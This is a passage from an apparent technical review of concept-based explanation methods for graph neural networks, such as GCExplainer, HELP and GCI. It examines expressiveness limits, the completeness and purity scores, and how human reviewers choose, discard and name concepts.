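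More expressive architectures can also solve the problem. Navuluru and colleagues describe layers that use the number of triangles around each edge. Other designs run a network on the subgraph around each node, or update vectors for groups of nodes instead of single ones. Jürß and colleagues got 100% on their ring task with HELP, a network that merges connected nodes in the same cluster. Each ring becomes one node, so the network can count the rings. An expressive architecture can represent a triangle, but the reviewer still needs evidence that a particular network learned to do so.

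How often the limit matters in real data depends on whether the goal is to classify graphs or to name the concepts a network uses. *Weisfeiler and Leman Go Measurement Modeling* (2023) found that 1-WL could distinguish all or almost all the different graphs or nodes in most of the benchmarks it examined, within three rounds. The paper also gives pairs of molecules from MUTAG that 1-WL can't distinguish. The general result is more reassuring about classification than about names, because a network can tell two molecules apart by an extra oxygen atom without representing the rings in either.

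Many networks are also weaker than 1-WL. To match it, a network's aggregation and update functions must always give different outputs for different inputs. A sum followed by a suitable small network can do this, but a mean or a maximum can't. *Model-Level GNN Explanations via Rule-to-Graph Readout for Logit Reconstruction* (Lu, Mills and colleagues, 2025) explains that a mean preserves only the proportions of different neighbours, and a maximum at best preserves which kinds are present. The nitrogen in a nitro group typically has one carbon and two oxygens as neighbours, while the nitrogen in a nitroso group has one carbon and one oxygen. After one layer that takes the maximum, the two nitrogens have the same embedding, but a drawing would show the missing oxygen.

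If a graph neural network averages the embeddings of each node's neighbours and all nodes start with identical features, every node in every graph ends up with the same embedding. The same happens with attention when its weights add up to 1. This probably explains why the attention network in Magister and Liò's comparison did badly on Tree-Cycles, Grid-House and Reddit-Binary, which have no informative node features, but well on House-Colour.

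### Better drawings

One remedy is to draw only the largest subgraph that all the examples of a concept share. Magister and colleagues suggest this but consider it extremely computationally intensive, even for small graphs. It would remove base nodes that appear in only one example, but not a carbon ring that happened to be in all of them. If all five examples were triangles, the shared subgraph would still be a triangle.

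TreeX, the method of Lu and colleagues, has a cheaper filter. It clusters the nodes within each graph, then counts how many members of a cluster have a given edge in their neighbourhood. If c(e) is that count for edge e, TreeX keeps the edge when

c(e) ≥ min( highest count of any edge, 5 )

This removes edges that only a few members could have received information about. But the count measures how much the neighbourhoods overlap, not whether an edge affects the embeddings. The two oxygens of a nitro group, for example, have nearly identical surroundings. If they formed a cluster in nitrobenzene, every edge in their three-hop neighbourhoods would have a count of 2, and TreeX would keep them all, including two edges of the carbon ring.

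HELP's drawings show the merged nodes in solid colours and their surroundings as transparent, so a reviewer can see much more clearly which nodes belong together. The surroundings can still matter. Jürß and colleagues found that HELP assigned identical pentagon parts to different concepts depending on how many connections the pentagon had.

Rooted subtrees, the computation trees that GraphTrail uses, are closer to what the network computes. Lu and colleagues prove that if the aggregation and update functions always give different outputs for different inputs, two nodes have the same embedding after l layers exactly when their l-step trees match. The tree and the embedding then contain the same information. A triangle and a six-node ring produce the same tree, so a reviewer who saw only the tree would have no reason to write "triangle".

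Trees are hard to read because nodes repeat. The three-layer tree for a triangle node has 15 entries, although the triangle has only three nodes. The tree for the attached middle node of a house has 137. Written descriptions aren't much easier to read. In an example from Niu and colleagues, "1,(2,13)(3,123)" describes a node labelled 1 with two neighbours. The neighbour labelled 2 has neighbours labelled 1 and 3, and the one labelled 3 has neighbours labelled 1, 2 and 3. Mapping the trees back onto atoms and bonds, as Niu and colleagues did for the purine ring, makes them readable but brings back details that the trees don't contain.

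For networks that aggregate with a mean or a maximum, even the tree shows more detail than the network distinguishes. Lu and colleagues propose adding a second vector, computed by a method such as the WL test, to the embeddings before clustering, so that different structures don't end up in one concept. This makes the clusters tidier by separating structures that the network doesn't distinguish, so the original clusters more accurately reflect what the network has learned.

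Finally, a program can draw the whole graph and colour each node by its cluster. *Subgraph Concept Networks* does this for the parts its network divides a graph into, but still uses n-hop drawings for single-node concepts. Colouring the whole graph removes the need to choose n and shows every member of a cluster instead of five. This works well for a molecule with 30 atoms, but a Reddit thread with 430 users would be much harder to read.

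The colours show where a concept occurs but not what the nodes have in common. If the data contained both triangles and separate six-node rings, both would appear in the same colour, and the reviewer would see that "triangle" was wrong. The five nearest examples might not reveal this, because they could all be triangles. If the data contained only triangles, neither the colours nor the examples would reveal the mistake, and someone would have to run the network on a six-node ring to find it.

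## Two scores for extracted concepts, completeness and purity

Inspecting drawings is slow, and two reviewers may disagree about what they see, so papers on GNN concepts also report scores. The two most common are completeness, which measures how well the concepts predict the labels, and purity, which measures how much the drawings of one concept differ. Magister and colleagues adapted completeness from work on image and text networks and introduced purity with GCExplainer.

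### Completeness

A method can return ten concepts that all matter for a class and still leave most of the predictions unexplained. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed completeness to detect this. They train a small network to rebuild one layer's activations from the concept scores, pass the result through the remaining layers of the original network, and measure the accuracy:

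completeness = (accuracy from concepts − chance) / (accuracy of the network − chance)

A completeness score of 0 means the concepts are no better than guessing, and 1 means they allow the same accuracy as the full activations. The score applies to a whole set of concepts. Suppose a label is positive when exactly one of two patterns is present, and each pattern independently occurs in half the inputs. Either pattern alone predicts the label no better than guessing, so its completeness is 0, but the two together have a completeness of 1.

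Magister and colleagues use a simpler version for GCExplainer. They train a decision tree, a classifier that asks a series of yes-or-no questions, to predict a node's label from its cluster number. Completeness is the tree's accuracy on test nodes, without any rescaling. If the tree is deep enough, it gives every node in a cluster the label that was most common there in the training data, so

completeness = (1/N) Σⱼ n(j, yⱼ)

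Here N is the number of test nodes, yⱼ is the most common training label in cluster j, and n(j, yⱼ) is the number of test nodes in cluster j with that label.

The simplified BA-Shapes network from earlier, which only adds up neighbours' values, serves as an example. With the base graph left out and k = 3, k-means grouped the 400 nodes of the 80 houses as follows.

| Cluster | Nodes | Tree's answer | Correct |
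|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 bottom | Bottom | 160 |
| 2 | 80 top, 80 middle | Top or middle | 80 |
| 3 | 80 middle | Middle | 80 |

The tree is right for 320 of the 400 nodes, so completeness is 0.80. With five clusters, each position in the house has its own cluster and completeness is 1.00. But this network has no learned weights and doesn't classify anything, so message passing alone can produce a perfect score on easy data.

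### True labels and network outputs

The tree learns from the true labels, and the score does not use the network's predictions, so completeness can exceed the network's accuracy. On BA-Shapes, Magister and colleagues report a completeness of 0.964 for a network with an accuracy of 0.956. Both figures fit a test set of 137 nodes, in which case the gap would be a single node. Even so, it shows that the network's accuracy is not an upper limit on completeness, contrary to the description in *Subgraph Concept Networks*.

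This can happen whenever the clusters match the true labels more closely than the network's predictions do. If a network labels a few roofs "middle" but k-means groups them with the other roofs, the tree will label them correctly. This raises the score, even though the tree disagrees with the network it is supposed to help explain. In the BAMultiShapes example, where the network misclassified every training graph with all three motifs, concepts that identified those graphs correctly would improve completeness and hide the fault.

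The obvious remedy is to train the tree on the network's predictions, which would turn completeness into a kind of fidelity. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, define model completeness along these lines. They ask how closely the best possible predictor could recover the network's numerical outputs from the concepts, and call the remaining error the model completeness error. They then prove that

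model completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error

The reconstruction error is the typical distance between an embedding and the version of it rebuilt from the concepts. The fidelity error is the typical change in the network's output when the rebuilt version replaces the original. Moving an embedding by some distance changes the network's output by at most L times that distance.

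K-means fits this framework if the centre of a node's cluster serves as the rebuilt embedding. The reconstruction error is then √(J/N), where J is the quantity that k-means minimises and N is now the number of clustered nodes. Replacing every embedding with its cluster centre and counting how many predictions change would also test GCExplainer's clusters, and it requires running only the final layer. If few predictions change, the network's predictions hardly depend on differences within clusters. The decision tree can't show this because it never runs the network.

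### Purity

Purity relies on graph edit distance, the smallest number of changes that turns one graph into another:

GED(g₁, g₂) = min Σᵢ c(eᵢ)

The minimum is over all sequences of edits e₁, e₂, … that turn g₁ into g₂, and c(eᵢ) is the cost of edit eᵢ. The usual edits add or delete a node or an edge, at a cost of 1 each.

Suppose the three most typical drawings of a BA-Shapes concept each show a bottom node with its two-hop neighbourhood. Two show a bare house, with five nodes and six edges. In the third, a random edge links the house to a base node. Turning the bare house into the third drawing takes two edits, one to add the node and one to add the edge.

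Magister and colleagues describe the calculation in their 2022 paper on concept graph networks. They compare the drawing nearest the cluster's centre, g₁, with the next two:

purity = ½ ( GED(g₁, g₂) + GED(g₁, g₃) )

In the example, purity is ½ (0 + 2) = 1. The name is confusing because a higher score means a less pure concept, and zero is perfect.

Purity is calculated by comparing drawings, so a cluster can score worse because of differences that the network can't detect. For example, the two-hop drawings of a node in a triangle and a node in a six-node ring differ by five edits, although the network gives both nodes the same embedding.

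### GCExplainer's scores

The table gives the scores that Magister and colleagues report for GCExplainer. The last two columns show the average purity of the concepts and the purity of the worst one.

| Dataset | Completeness | Network's test accuracy | Average purity | Worst purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 0.964 | 0.956 | 3.375 | 10.0 |
| BA-Community | 0.678 | 0.952 | 4.923 | 11.0 |
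| BA-Grid | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.000 | 0.0 |
| Tree-Cycles | 0.949 | 0.955 | 1.167 | 4.0 |
| Tree-Grid | 0.965 | 0.957 | 3.100 | 8.5 |
| Mutagenicity | 0.713 | 0.869 | 6.968 | 14.5 |
| Reddit-Binary | 0.967 | 0.899 | 5.400 | 14.0 |

The completeness scores average 0.891, although the paper's abstract gives 0.753. The accuracies for BA-Community and BA-Grid are also swapped between two places in the paper, and the table uses the values from the paper's list of trained models.

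Mutagenicity is arguably a weaker result than BA-Community, even though BA-Community has the lowest completeness. Random guessing would be right an eighth of the time on BA-Community, which has eight classes, but half the time on Mutagenicity. Rescaling the scores to account for this, as Yeh and colleagues do, gives about 0.67 for BA-Community and 0.58 for Mutagenicity. The Mutagenicity concepts therefore cover little more than half the distance between guessing and the network's accuracy. Magister and colleagues overstate this result when they say that the concepts describe 71.3% of the dataset.

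Completeness also ignores distinctions that don't affect the label. K-means on t-SNE-compressed embeddings recovered more of the eight house concepts than k-means on raw embeddings, but its completeness on BA-Shapes never exceeded 0.810. Distinguishing the near side of a house from the far side doesn't raise the score, because both bottom nodes have the same label. By contrast, hierarchical clustering reached a completeness of 1.000 on BA-Grid, but Magister and colleagues judged its drawings impure and harder to interpret. They recommend using both scores together with the drawings.

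### What purity leaves out

Because graph edit distance is slow to compute, Magister and colleagues calculate each concept's purity from only the three examples nearest the centre of its cluster. Mutagenicity has about 131,500 atoms, or roughly 4,400 for each of its 30 concepts, so the average purity score covers a very small share of the data. A cluster could score well even if the examples farther from its centre contained many different structures. The GCExplainer paper suggests also comparing the examples farthest from the centre, which would be a much harder test.

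The calculation also leaves out any drawing with more than 15 nodes. Magister and colleagues consider this limit sufficient because the expected motifs are smaller, but a drawing also includes the nodes around the motif. If base nodes have ten neighbours each, the two-hop drawing for the attached middle node of a house has exactly 15 nodes, so one more neighbour would exclude it. The limit therefore removes the largest drawings, which are often the hardest for a reviewer to read.

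Some concepts apparently received no purity score. Edit distances are whole numbers, and each concept's score averages at most three of them, so ten concepts can't have an average purity of 3.375, but eight can if their scores total 27. At least two of the ten BA-Shapes concepts must therefore be missing from the average. The perfect result for BA-Grid probably leaves out concepts too, since a drawing centred on a well-connected base node would usually be too large to be scored.

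The purity scores in the 2022 paper are not comparable with these, because they are minimums, meaning the purity of the best concept in each network, and because drawings were limited to between 10 and 13 nodes depending on the dataset. A low minimum shows only that a network has at least one pure concept. Magister and colleagues describe the 2022 scores as nearly optimal, but GCExplainer's minimum scores in 2021 were already perfect on six of the seven datasets and 1 on BA-Community.

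Jürß and colleagues criticise purity on other grounds. The score ignores node features, so a chain of three carbon atoms counts as identical to a nitro group, which is also three atoms in a row. Two chemical groups with very different effects can be a single edit apart, while a large edit distance may come from irrelevant surroundings. Jürß and colleagues also object that a concept must have only one structure to score well. The length of a carbon chain may hardly matter for a molecule's properties, in which case a network is right to treat short and long chains alike, but doing so worsens its purity score.

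Their alternative, conformity, is the percentage of a concept's subgraphs whose structure accounts for at least 10% of that concept. If a concept contains 60 rings, 30 nitro groups and ten other structures that occur once each, its conformity is 90%. On Mutagenicity, concepts from their method, HELP, averaged 83.6% conformity, compared with 16.5% for GCExplainer's.

Part of that gap probably comes from the definition, since HELP's concepts can be just a few atoms, while GCExplainer's are whole neighbourhoods, which rarely repeat exactly in real molecules. The 10% threshold is also arbitrary. A concept with eleven equally common structures would have a conformity of zero. Conformity requires checking whether subgraphs have the same structure, which was still too slow for GCExplainer's concepts on Reddit-Binary.

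### Scoring concepts for whole graphs

GCExplainer assigns concepts to individual nodes, but in graph classification the label applies to the whole graph. Magister and colleagues originally had the tree predict the graph's label from one node's concept, and averaged the accuracy over all nodes.

STARS shows why this can't work in general. The label depends on the number of stars, which can't be determined from one node's concept, even if the concepts are perfect. Suppose there are 100 graphs with one star, 100 with two, and 100 in the last class, half with three stars and half with four. Together they contain 100, 200 and 350 star centres. Given a node with the concept "star centre", the tree does best by predicting the last class, which is right 54% of the time. A node from the random base graph is even less informative, since every graph contains many of them.

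The published scores agree. On STARS, *Subgraph Concept Networks* reports single-node completeness between 35% and 62% for networks that are about 99% accurate.

This makes GCExplainer's completeness score of 0.967 on Reddit-Binary rather suspicious. The tree used only a single user's concept, yet it was more accurate than the network, which used the whole thread. *Subgraph Concept Networks* reports only 61% to 70% for single nodes on the same dataset. The two papers used different networks, but such a large gap suggests that they also calculated the score differently.

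In April 2026, Magister and Liò gave the tree concept counts for the whole graph instead. For STARS, a tree that receives the number of star centres needs only two tests, whether there is more than one and whether there are more than two. Jürß and colleagues, including Magister and Liò, had already proposed essentially the same change in 2023.

The table compares count-based completeness with accuracy, in percent, for two of the networks that Magister and Liò trained. One uses their Concept Graph Convolution and the other uses the attention layer GAT.

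| Dataset | Concept Graph Convolution, completeness | Accuracy | GAT, completeness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 99.1 | 99.2 | 49.8 | 50.0 |
| Grid-House | 50.0 | 55.4 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| STARS | 98.5 | 98.9 | 54.7 | 33.3 |
| House-Colour | 97.1 | 98.4 | 97.2 | 98.2 |
| Mutagenicity | 71.7 | 77.4 | 71.4 | 76.6 |
| Reddit-Binary | 84.5 | 87.6 | 69.0 | 48.1 |

Counts solve the problem on STARS. The GAT results raise another problem, because the network did no better than guessing on STARS and Reddit-Binary, yet its concepts predicted the label about 21 percentage points more accurately than the network did.

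The likely reason is that the counts reveal the graph's size. Without informative node features, a GAT gives every node the same embedding and therefore the same concept, so the only useful number in the list of counts is the number of nodes. Graphs with more stars tend to be larger, and the two kinds of Reddit thread may also differ in size. On Grid, where both classes have the same average size by design, the GAT's completeness was no better than chance.

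A count-based score therefore needs a baseline. Jürß and colleagues suggest measuring how well the original node features predict the label without edge information. For Mutagenicity, this means counting the atoms of each element. These counts reached 62.1%, compared with 77.5% for GCExplainer's concepts and 73.7% for HELP's. On BBBP, a set of molecules labelled by whether they can cross from the blood into the brain, the baseline reached 79.4% and HELP's concepts 80.8%. Without the baseline, a reader might credit the concepts with a result that mostly comes from knowing which atoms are present.

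### Scores for parts of a graph

Completeness for the Subgraph Concept Network is a percentage calculated in three ways: from the concept of one part of the graph, from the concepts of all parts together, and from those concepts plus the parts' importance scores.

| Dataset | One part | All parts | All parts and importance scores | Network's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 55.9 | 61.6 | 97.6 | 99.4 |
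| Grid-House | 52.0 | 57.4 | 82.3 | 89.5 |
| STARS | 55.2 | 76.5 | 98.1 | 99.1 |
| House-Colour | 48.0 | 50.4 | 98.3 | 99.6 |
| Mutagenicity | 56.6 | 56.6 | 76.7 | 80.5 |
| Reddit-Binary | 56.8 | 59.4 | 88.6 | 91.2 |

The low scores for single parts are unsurprising. In Grid, one part may contain only the base graph, which occurs in both classes. Combining all the parts raises completeness on Grid by less than six percentage points, although it should solve this problem. Adding the importance scores raises completeness from 61.6% to 97.6%.

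The high completeness figures seem to be weaker evidence that the network discovers a complete set of subgraph concepts than its designers take them to be. The network's readout receives only the importance scores, so a decision tree that also receives them should come close to the network's accuracy whatever the concepts are. On House-Colour, the concepts without the scores predict the label about as well as a coin toss, so a reviewer who understood every part's concept but ignored the scores would still not know which class the network would choose.

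*Subgraph Concept Networks* doesn't report purity because subgraph concepts are much larger than node concepts, which makes the graph edit distance infeasible to compute. Magister and Liò don't report purity for the Concept Graph Convolution either. They judge how coherent its concepts are by looking at them.

Without purity, neither paper has a direct measure of whether a concept's examples look alike, and completeness can't replace it. On Grid, the comparison network with DiffPool had a completeness of 81.6% for single parts, well above the Subgraph Concept Network's 55.9%. But in the graphs that the designers inspected, DiffPool had put nearly all the nodes into one part, as it had on STARS, so a reviewer would have nothing to name.

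## How a reviewer chooses, discards and names concepts

Magister and colleagues presented GCExplainer at a 2021 workshop on human-in-the-loop learning, a phrase they also used in the paper's subtitle. A person using the method decides how many concepts there are, how much of the graph each drawing shows, which concepts to ignore and what to call the rest.

### The review loop

GCExplainer formally leaves only k and n to the user, but its designers made several other decisions when they presented their results. In order, the decisions are:

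| Decision | What the reviewer has to go on | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Set k, the number of clusters | A plot of the embeddings, and a guess at how many patterns the data contain | The clusters and both scores |
| Set n, the reach of each drawing | The size of the expected motif | The drawings and the purity score |
| Look at the drawings | Five examples per cluster, with class labels | Nothing yet |
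| Discard clusters that look like noise | The drawings, and knowledge of how the data arose | Which concepts the explanation includes |
| Name the other clusters | The drawings, the class labels and subject knowledge | How people understand the explanation |
| Change k or n and repeat | Completeness, purity and the earlier drawings | Everything above |

For k, Magister and colleagues suggest looking at a plot of the embeddings or using a silhouette plot, which shows how well each node fits its cluster. A node's silhouette value is

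s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the node's average distance to the rest of its own cluster and b is its average distance to the nearest other cluster. In the simplified BA-Shapes network, with k = 3, a near bottom node has a value of about 0.5. With k = 5, every position in the house has its own cluster of identical nodes, so every node has the maximum value of 1. The silhouette plot would therefore lead a reviewer to k = 5, whether or not anyone cares about the difference between the near and far sides of a house.

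In a t-SNE plot of the real BA-Shapes network, Magister and colleagues counted ten distinct groups, four of which mixed nodes from different classes.

The GCExplainer paper lets the user choose n, which sets the size of the drawing. People who know the data can then explore it at different scales, and the best size depends on the network's architecture and performance. The purity score gives some feedback, but according to the paper, a score above zero can mean that n is too small, that n is too large, or that k is too low and the cluster mixes several concepts.

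### Choosing k and n on BA-Shapes

Magister and colleagues tried nine combinations on BA-Shapes. Completeness depends only on k, while purity (where zero is best) depends on both settings.

| k | Completeness | Purity, n = 1 | Purity, n = 2 | Purity, n = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.810 | 8.375 | 1.000 | 6.000 |
| 10 | 0.964 | 3.500 | 3.375 | 5.500 |
| 15 | 0.956 | 3.455 | 2.417 | 0.000 |

They preferred k = 10 and n = 2. Completeness clearly rules out k = 5, but it is hardly a basis for choosing between 10 and 15, where the difference is probably a single test node. The better argument against k = 15 is that the drawings became redundant above ten clusters, though that is a judgement by eye.

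The purity scores don't support Magister and colleagues' choice. They don't discuss the best score in the table, a perfect 0.000 at k = 15 and n = 3. Among the two-hop drawings (n = 2), the best score is at k = 5. They write that n = 2 is the best setting for every k they tried, but this is true only for k = 5 and k = 10.

A likely explanation is that the purity calculation skips drawings with more than 15 nodes, though this is an inference. The score of 3.455 at k = 15 and n = 1 is only possible if eleven concepts were scored, so four of the fifteen had no score even at n = 1, where the drawings are smallest. At n = 3, many more would have no score. In the simplified example, the three-hop drawing for a far bottom node has only six nodes, while the drawings for all other positions in the house have 15 or more. The six-node drawings would also look the same in almost every house. One cluster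 of far bottom nodes could therefore produce a perfect average alone, in which case Magister and colleagues were right to ignore the score.

### Where looking overruled the scores

Magister and colleagues repeated the experiment on Reddit-Binary. At k = 20, average purity was 2.056 for n = 1, 9.000 for n = 2 and 6.000 for n = 3. They chose n = 2, even though n = 1 had the best score, because the one-hop drawings were so simple that different concepts looked alike. With two hops, they could see more clearly which concepts showed users reacting to a topic and which showed experts answering questions.

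This seems like the right decision, because purity is a poor guide to n. Small drawings can't differ much, and at n = 0 each drawing would be a single node, so every cluster would be perfectly pure. A reviewer who only minimised the purity score would end up with drawings that show no structure.

The evidence for k = 20 is weaker. Magister and colleagues also tried 30 and 40, and concluded that 20 was enough because the completeness scores repeated. But average purity was also the same for all three values of k, at 2.056 for n = 1 and 6.000 for n = 3. Doubling the number of clusters should change some of the drawings nearest the cluster centres, so averages that match to three decimal places suggest that some of the runs used the same clusters. Completeness varied little between runs of k-means, but still more than it did between the three values of k. The drawings at k = 30 looked redundant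 to them, which is better evidence for the lower number. However, they used k = 30 for this dataset when they compared clustering methods.

BA-Grid is the other clear case. Magister and colleagues rejected hierarchical clustering there because its drawings were impure, even though its completeness was 1.000. They couldn't compare it with k-means by purity score, because the hierarchical clusters on that layer received none. K-means also reached a completeness of 1.000 there, so choosing it for its drawings didn't reduce completeness.

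On Tree-Cycles, the same preference did mean accepting a lower completeness score. The best score was 0.983 for hierarchical clustering and 0.949 for k-means, but Magister and colleagues again decided by looking at the drawings. The purity scores were consistent with their choice, as the hierarchical clusters with the highest completeness had a worse average purity (4.345) than GCExplainer's standard setting (1.167). The researchers concluded that completeness and purity can guide a user but are "insufficient to pick a suitable k and n".

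### Discarding clusters and details

GCExplainer found ten concepts in BA-Shapes, but Magister and colleagues showed only the ones they considered most meaningful. They removed noisy clusters of base-graph nodes because these were not the motifs they were looking for.

Discarding the base-graph clusters makes the results easier to read, but the explanation then doesn't cover how the network recognises almost half the nodes. Magister and colleagues see a benefit in these clusters, which the reviewer also loses, because they show that the method considers more than a preselected group of nodes and could therefore discover something new.

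With real data, nobody knows in advance which clusters are background. A chemist who sees a cluster of ordinary carbon and hydrogen atoms might well discard it as noise, even if it is the only sign that the network relies on a misleading side chain.

Reviewers also discard details within a drawing. In one BA-Shapes concept, two of the drawings had an extra edge, which Magister and colleagues disregarded as one of the dataset's random edges. In another concept, they treated the edge attaching the house to the base graph as important. This difference is reasonable, since every house has an attaching edge and only some have a random one. But they also knew how the dataset had been made, and someone who didn't couldn't easily tell whether the extra edge in the two drawings was noise or part of a second pattern.

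### Naming what remains

The class labels above the drawings can help a reviewer find faults. On BA-Community, the labels showed that one cluster contained both the top and bottom nodes of houses. Magister and colleagues concluded that the network didn't separate the two roles clearly.

On Reddit-Binary, they used the class labels to name concepts. Two concepts looked very similar but had different labels, so they interpreted one as people asking an expert questions and the other as users reacting to a topic. Since this distinction came from the labels rather than the drawings, it would be circular to say that the network put a thread in the discussion class because it contains "users reacting to a topic".

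Mutagenicity was harder to interpret. Carbon rings appeared in three of the clusters shown, but one had examples from both classes, another only from class 1, and the third only from class 0, so there was no clear way to connect rings with mutagenicity. The nitro group appeared in only one drawing of a fourth cluster, where Magister and colleagues circled it in red. A reviewer who wasn't expecting a nitro group would probably have missed it, or treated it as an oddity in a cluster about something else. Magister and colleagues suggest that the network's lower accuracy or a poor choice of k and n may be to blame.

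Rare concepts need even more subject knowledge. Concept graph networks produced one Reddit-Binary concept with only three members, which Magister and colleagues thought might represent users who were also active in other threads. They acknowledge that they lacked the expertise to confirm whether the rare patterns in the two real-world datasets matched what people would expect. The display always has five places, so when a concept has fewer than five members, nodes from other concepts fill the rest. The researchers greyed out these nodes. Without the grey, a reviewer might look for something that all five have in common.

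### Domain knowledge or tuning

In making these choices, the reviewer may be adding knowledge that the scores don't capture. For example, no score measures whether a Reddit-Binary drawing is large enough to show a conversation.

A less favourable interpretation is that the reviewer adjusts the settings until the expected motif appears. Magister and colleagues chose the number of hops, n, to fit the motif they knew was there, using two for a house and three for the larger ring in Tree-Cycles. They report no outside participants, so the same people designed the method, chose the settings, discarded clusters and named the rest, knowing what was planted in the synthetic data.

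Both interpretations are partly right, because some choices can distort the results more than others. Changing n affects only the drawings and can't make k-means group the roofs of different houses together, so that grouping is evidence about the embeddings. But any two-hop drawing centred on a house node contains the whole house, so finding a house in the drawing is not a discovery when n is 2 or more.

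Changing k affects the clusters, but Magister and colleagues tried so few values that it would be hard to produce a convincing false pattern this way. Discarding and naming concepts leave much more room for error, particularly with molecules, because a chemist can find several familiar groups in almost any set of drawings. Other people can check a name against the planted motif on BA-Shapes but not on Mutagenicity, so a reviewer's expectations matter most on Mutagenicity, and their effect is also hardest to notice there.

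Later papers can also make such choices look more objective than they were. In 2022, Magister and colleagues reused k = 10 and k = 30 as recommended values and described them as coming from a grid search that compared completeness and purity. That description leaves out the drawings, the embedding plots and the knowledge of the motifs, which had also influenced the original choice. They also said they carried over the recommended values of n, but they used four hops for Reddit-Binary and Tree-Cycles, where the 2021 paper had preferred two and used three.

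### How much choice later methods leave

Most later methods still require someone to set the number of concepts or a limit on it. They differ more in how easily a reviewer can change that number after seeing the results.

| Method | What sets the number of concepts | To change it | Concepts to inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCExplainer | k | Cluster again | 10 or 30 |
| Concept graph network | Number of units, as an upper limit | Train the network again | Up to 2^m for m units |
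| GLGExplainer | Number of prototypes | Train the explainer again | 2, 4 or 6 |
| HELP | Number of clusters in each pooling step | Train the network again | Up to that number at each step |
| Subgraph Concept Network | Number of parts, and units per concept vector | Train the network again | Concepts for nodes, parts and whole graphs |

GCExplainer is the easiest to adjust because rerunning k-means doesn't affect the network. But with 30 concepts and five drawings of each, the reviewer has 150 drawings to look at, and has to start again after every change to k.

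Concept graph networks require the user to set only an upper limit on the number of concepts. Magister and colleagues present this as making the user's job easier, but they also say that the networks often produce many concepts, some of which may look redundant. They showed only five concepts for the more complex datasets. They suggest using the formula for each class to decide which concepts to inspect. This is sensible because the formulas are short, but it leaves out any concept that affects the prediction without appearing in the formula.

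GLGExplainer asks a person to inspect the fewest concepts. Azzolin and colleagues used the smallest number of prototypes that gave satisfactory fidelity and purity on validation data, citing psychologist George Miller's 1956 paper on the limits of human information processing. Their purity score differs from GCExplainer's. They label each local explanation with the motif it matches, and a higher score is better. For BAMultiShapes, the results were:

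| Prototypes | Fidelity | Purity (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| 6 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| 8 | 0.95 | 0.91 |

They chose six, but the rule doesn't define "satisfactory", and someone who cared more about purity could reasonably have chosen eight. Fidelity alone can't determine the number. In the first row, two prototypes predict the network's output almost as well as six, but each contains such a mixture of motifs that a reviewer would struggle to name it.

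People still have to name the concepts. GLGExplainer's raw formulas identify prototypes by number. Azzolin and colleagues looked at a representative of each prototype and replaced the numbers with names such as "NO2", "Others" and "Mix". They then rewrote "Mix" as the combination of shapes it contained. The final formula is much easier to read than the raw one, but part of its meaning comes from this rewriting.

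Jürß and colleagues argue that HELP isn't very sensitive to the number of clusters as long as that number is slightly too high, because surplus clusters merely split a concept into finer ones. For example, houses with one outside neighbour and houses with two might become separate concepts. This may not hurt accuracy, but it gives the reviewer more concepts to inspect and more distinctions that may not matter to the prediction. HELP also merges clusters whose centres are close together, so someone has to choose a distance threshold too.

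*Subgraph Concept Networks* describes the need to set the number of parts as the method's core limitation, one shared by networks based on learned prototypes. Its designers used two, four or ten parts, depending on the dataset. They suspect that four was too few for Grid-House and that ten was too many for Mutagenicity and Reddit-Binary. Their evidence that ten was too many is a utilisation score, which measures how strongly nodes belong to their parts. It was 0.68 on Mutagenicity and 0.51 on Reddit-Binary, compared with at least 0.89 on the synthetic datasets. They suggest using such scores to choose the number of parts, but a reviewer would see them only after training and would then have to retrain the network.

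In Concept Graph Convolutions, Magister and Liò extract concepts at every layer, which adds to the reviewer's work. A reviewer who wants to follow how a concept develops through a three-layer network has three sets of clusters to inspect and name, and a mistaken name in the first layer can affect how they interpret the next two.

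## Testing a label and correcting a concept by hand

A reviewer who names a cluster "nitro group" usually bases the name on five drawings. *GCI* (Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues, 2023) proposed a stricter check, in which a program compares the name with every graph in the cluster. If a network computes its predictions from concepts, a reviewer can also change a concept by hand and see whether the prediction changes.

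### Writing a label as a function

In GCI (Graph Concept Interpretation), the reviewer writes each label as a function h that takes a graph and returns 1 for yes or 0 for no. For "contains a nitro group", the function could search a molecule for a nitrogen bonded to two oxygens. The reviewer then has to decide whether that means exactly two or at least two, a choice that a chemist looking at drawings might never have had to make. The nitrogen in a nitrate ester has three oxygen neighbours, so it passes a test for "at least two" but fails a test for "exactly two".

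The alignment between a cluster G and a label h is the share of the cluster that fits the label:

q(G, h) = (graphs in G for which h returns 1) / (all graphs in G)

GCI calculates this for every pair of cluster and label and shows the results as a matrix. The reviewer can then revise the labels that fit badly and rerun the functions.

Kazhdan and colleagues first tried this on 1,000 BA graphs, half of them blue, a quarter red and a quarter yellow. GCExplainer's three clusters matched the three colours almost perfectly. The alignment dropped clearly when the researchers moved 20% of the graphs to other clusters, and when they shuffled all of them. They argue that this drop would have been much harder to see in drawings, which seems right.

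But even a shuffled cluster would score about 0.5 for "blue", because half of all the graphs are blue. An alignment score therefore means little until the reviewer knows how common the label is in the whole dataset.

### A label that fits 80% of a cluster

The next dataset had 500 blue graphs and 500 red ones, and 400 of the red graphs had a square attached. The class depended only on colour. With k = 2, GCExplainer produced a blue cluster and a red one. If the split was clean, "has a square" has an alignment of 0.80 with the red cluster.

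Someone looking at a few drawings could easily choose this label, because five randomly chosen red graphs would all have squares about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Running the function on all 500 graphs shows that 100 of them don't fit the label.

The table compares four labels for the red cluster. The second column gives GCI's alignment, and the third gives the share of all graphs fitting the label that are in the cluster. F1 combines the two.

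| Label | Share of the cluster that fits | Share of fitting graphs in the cluster | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Has a square | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Red with a square | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Has at least one edge | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

Kazhdan and colleagues call GCI's measure precision, but it ignores graphs outside the cluster, so it doesn't penalise labels that are too broad. "Has at least one edge" scores as well as "red". If one label implies another, as "phenyl group" implies "aromatic ring", the broader label always scores at least as well.

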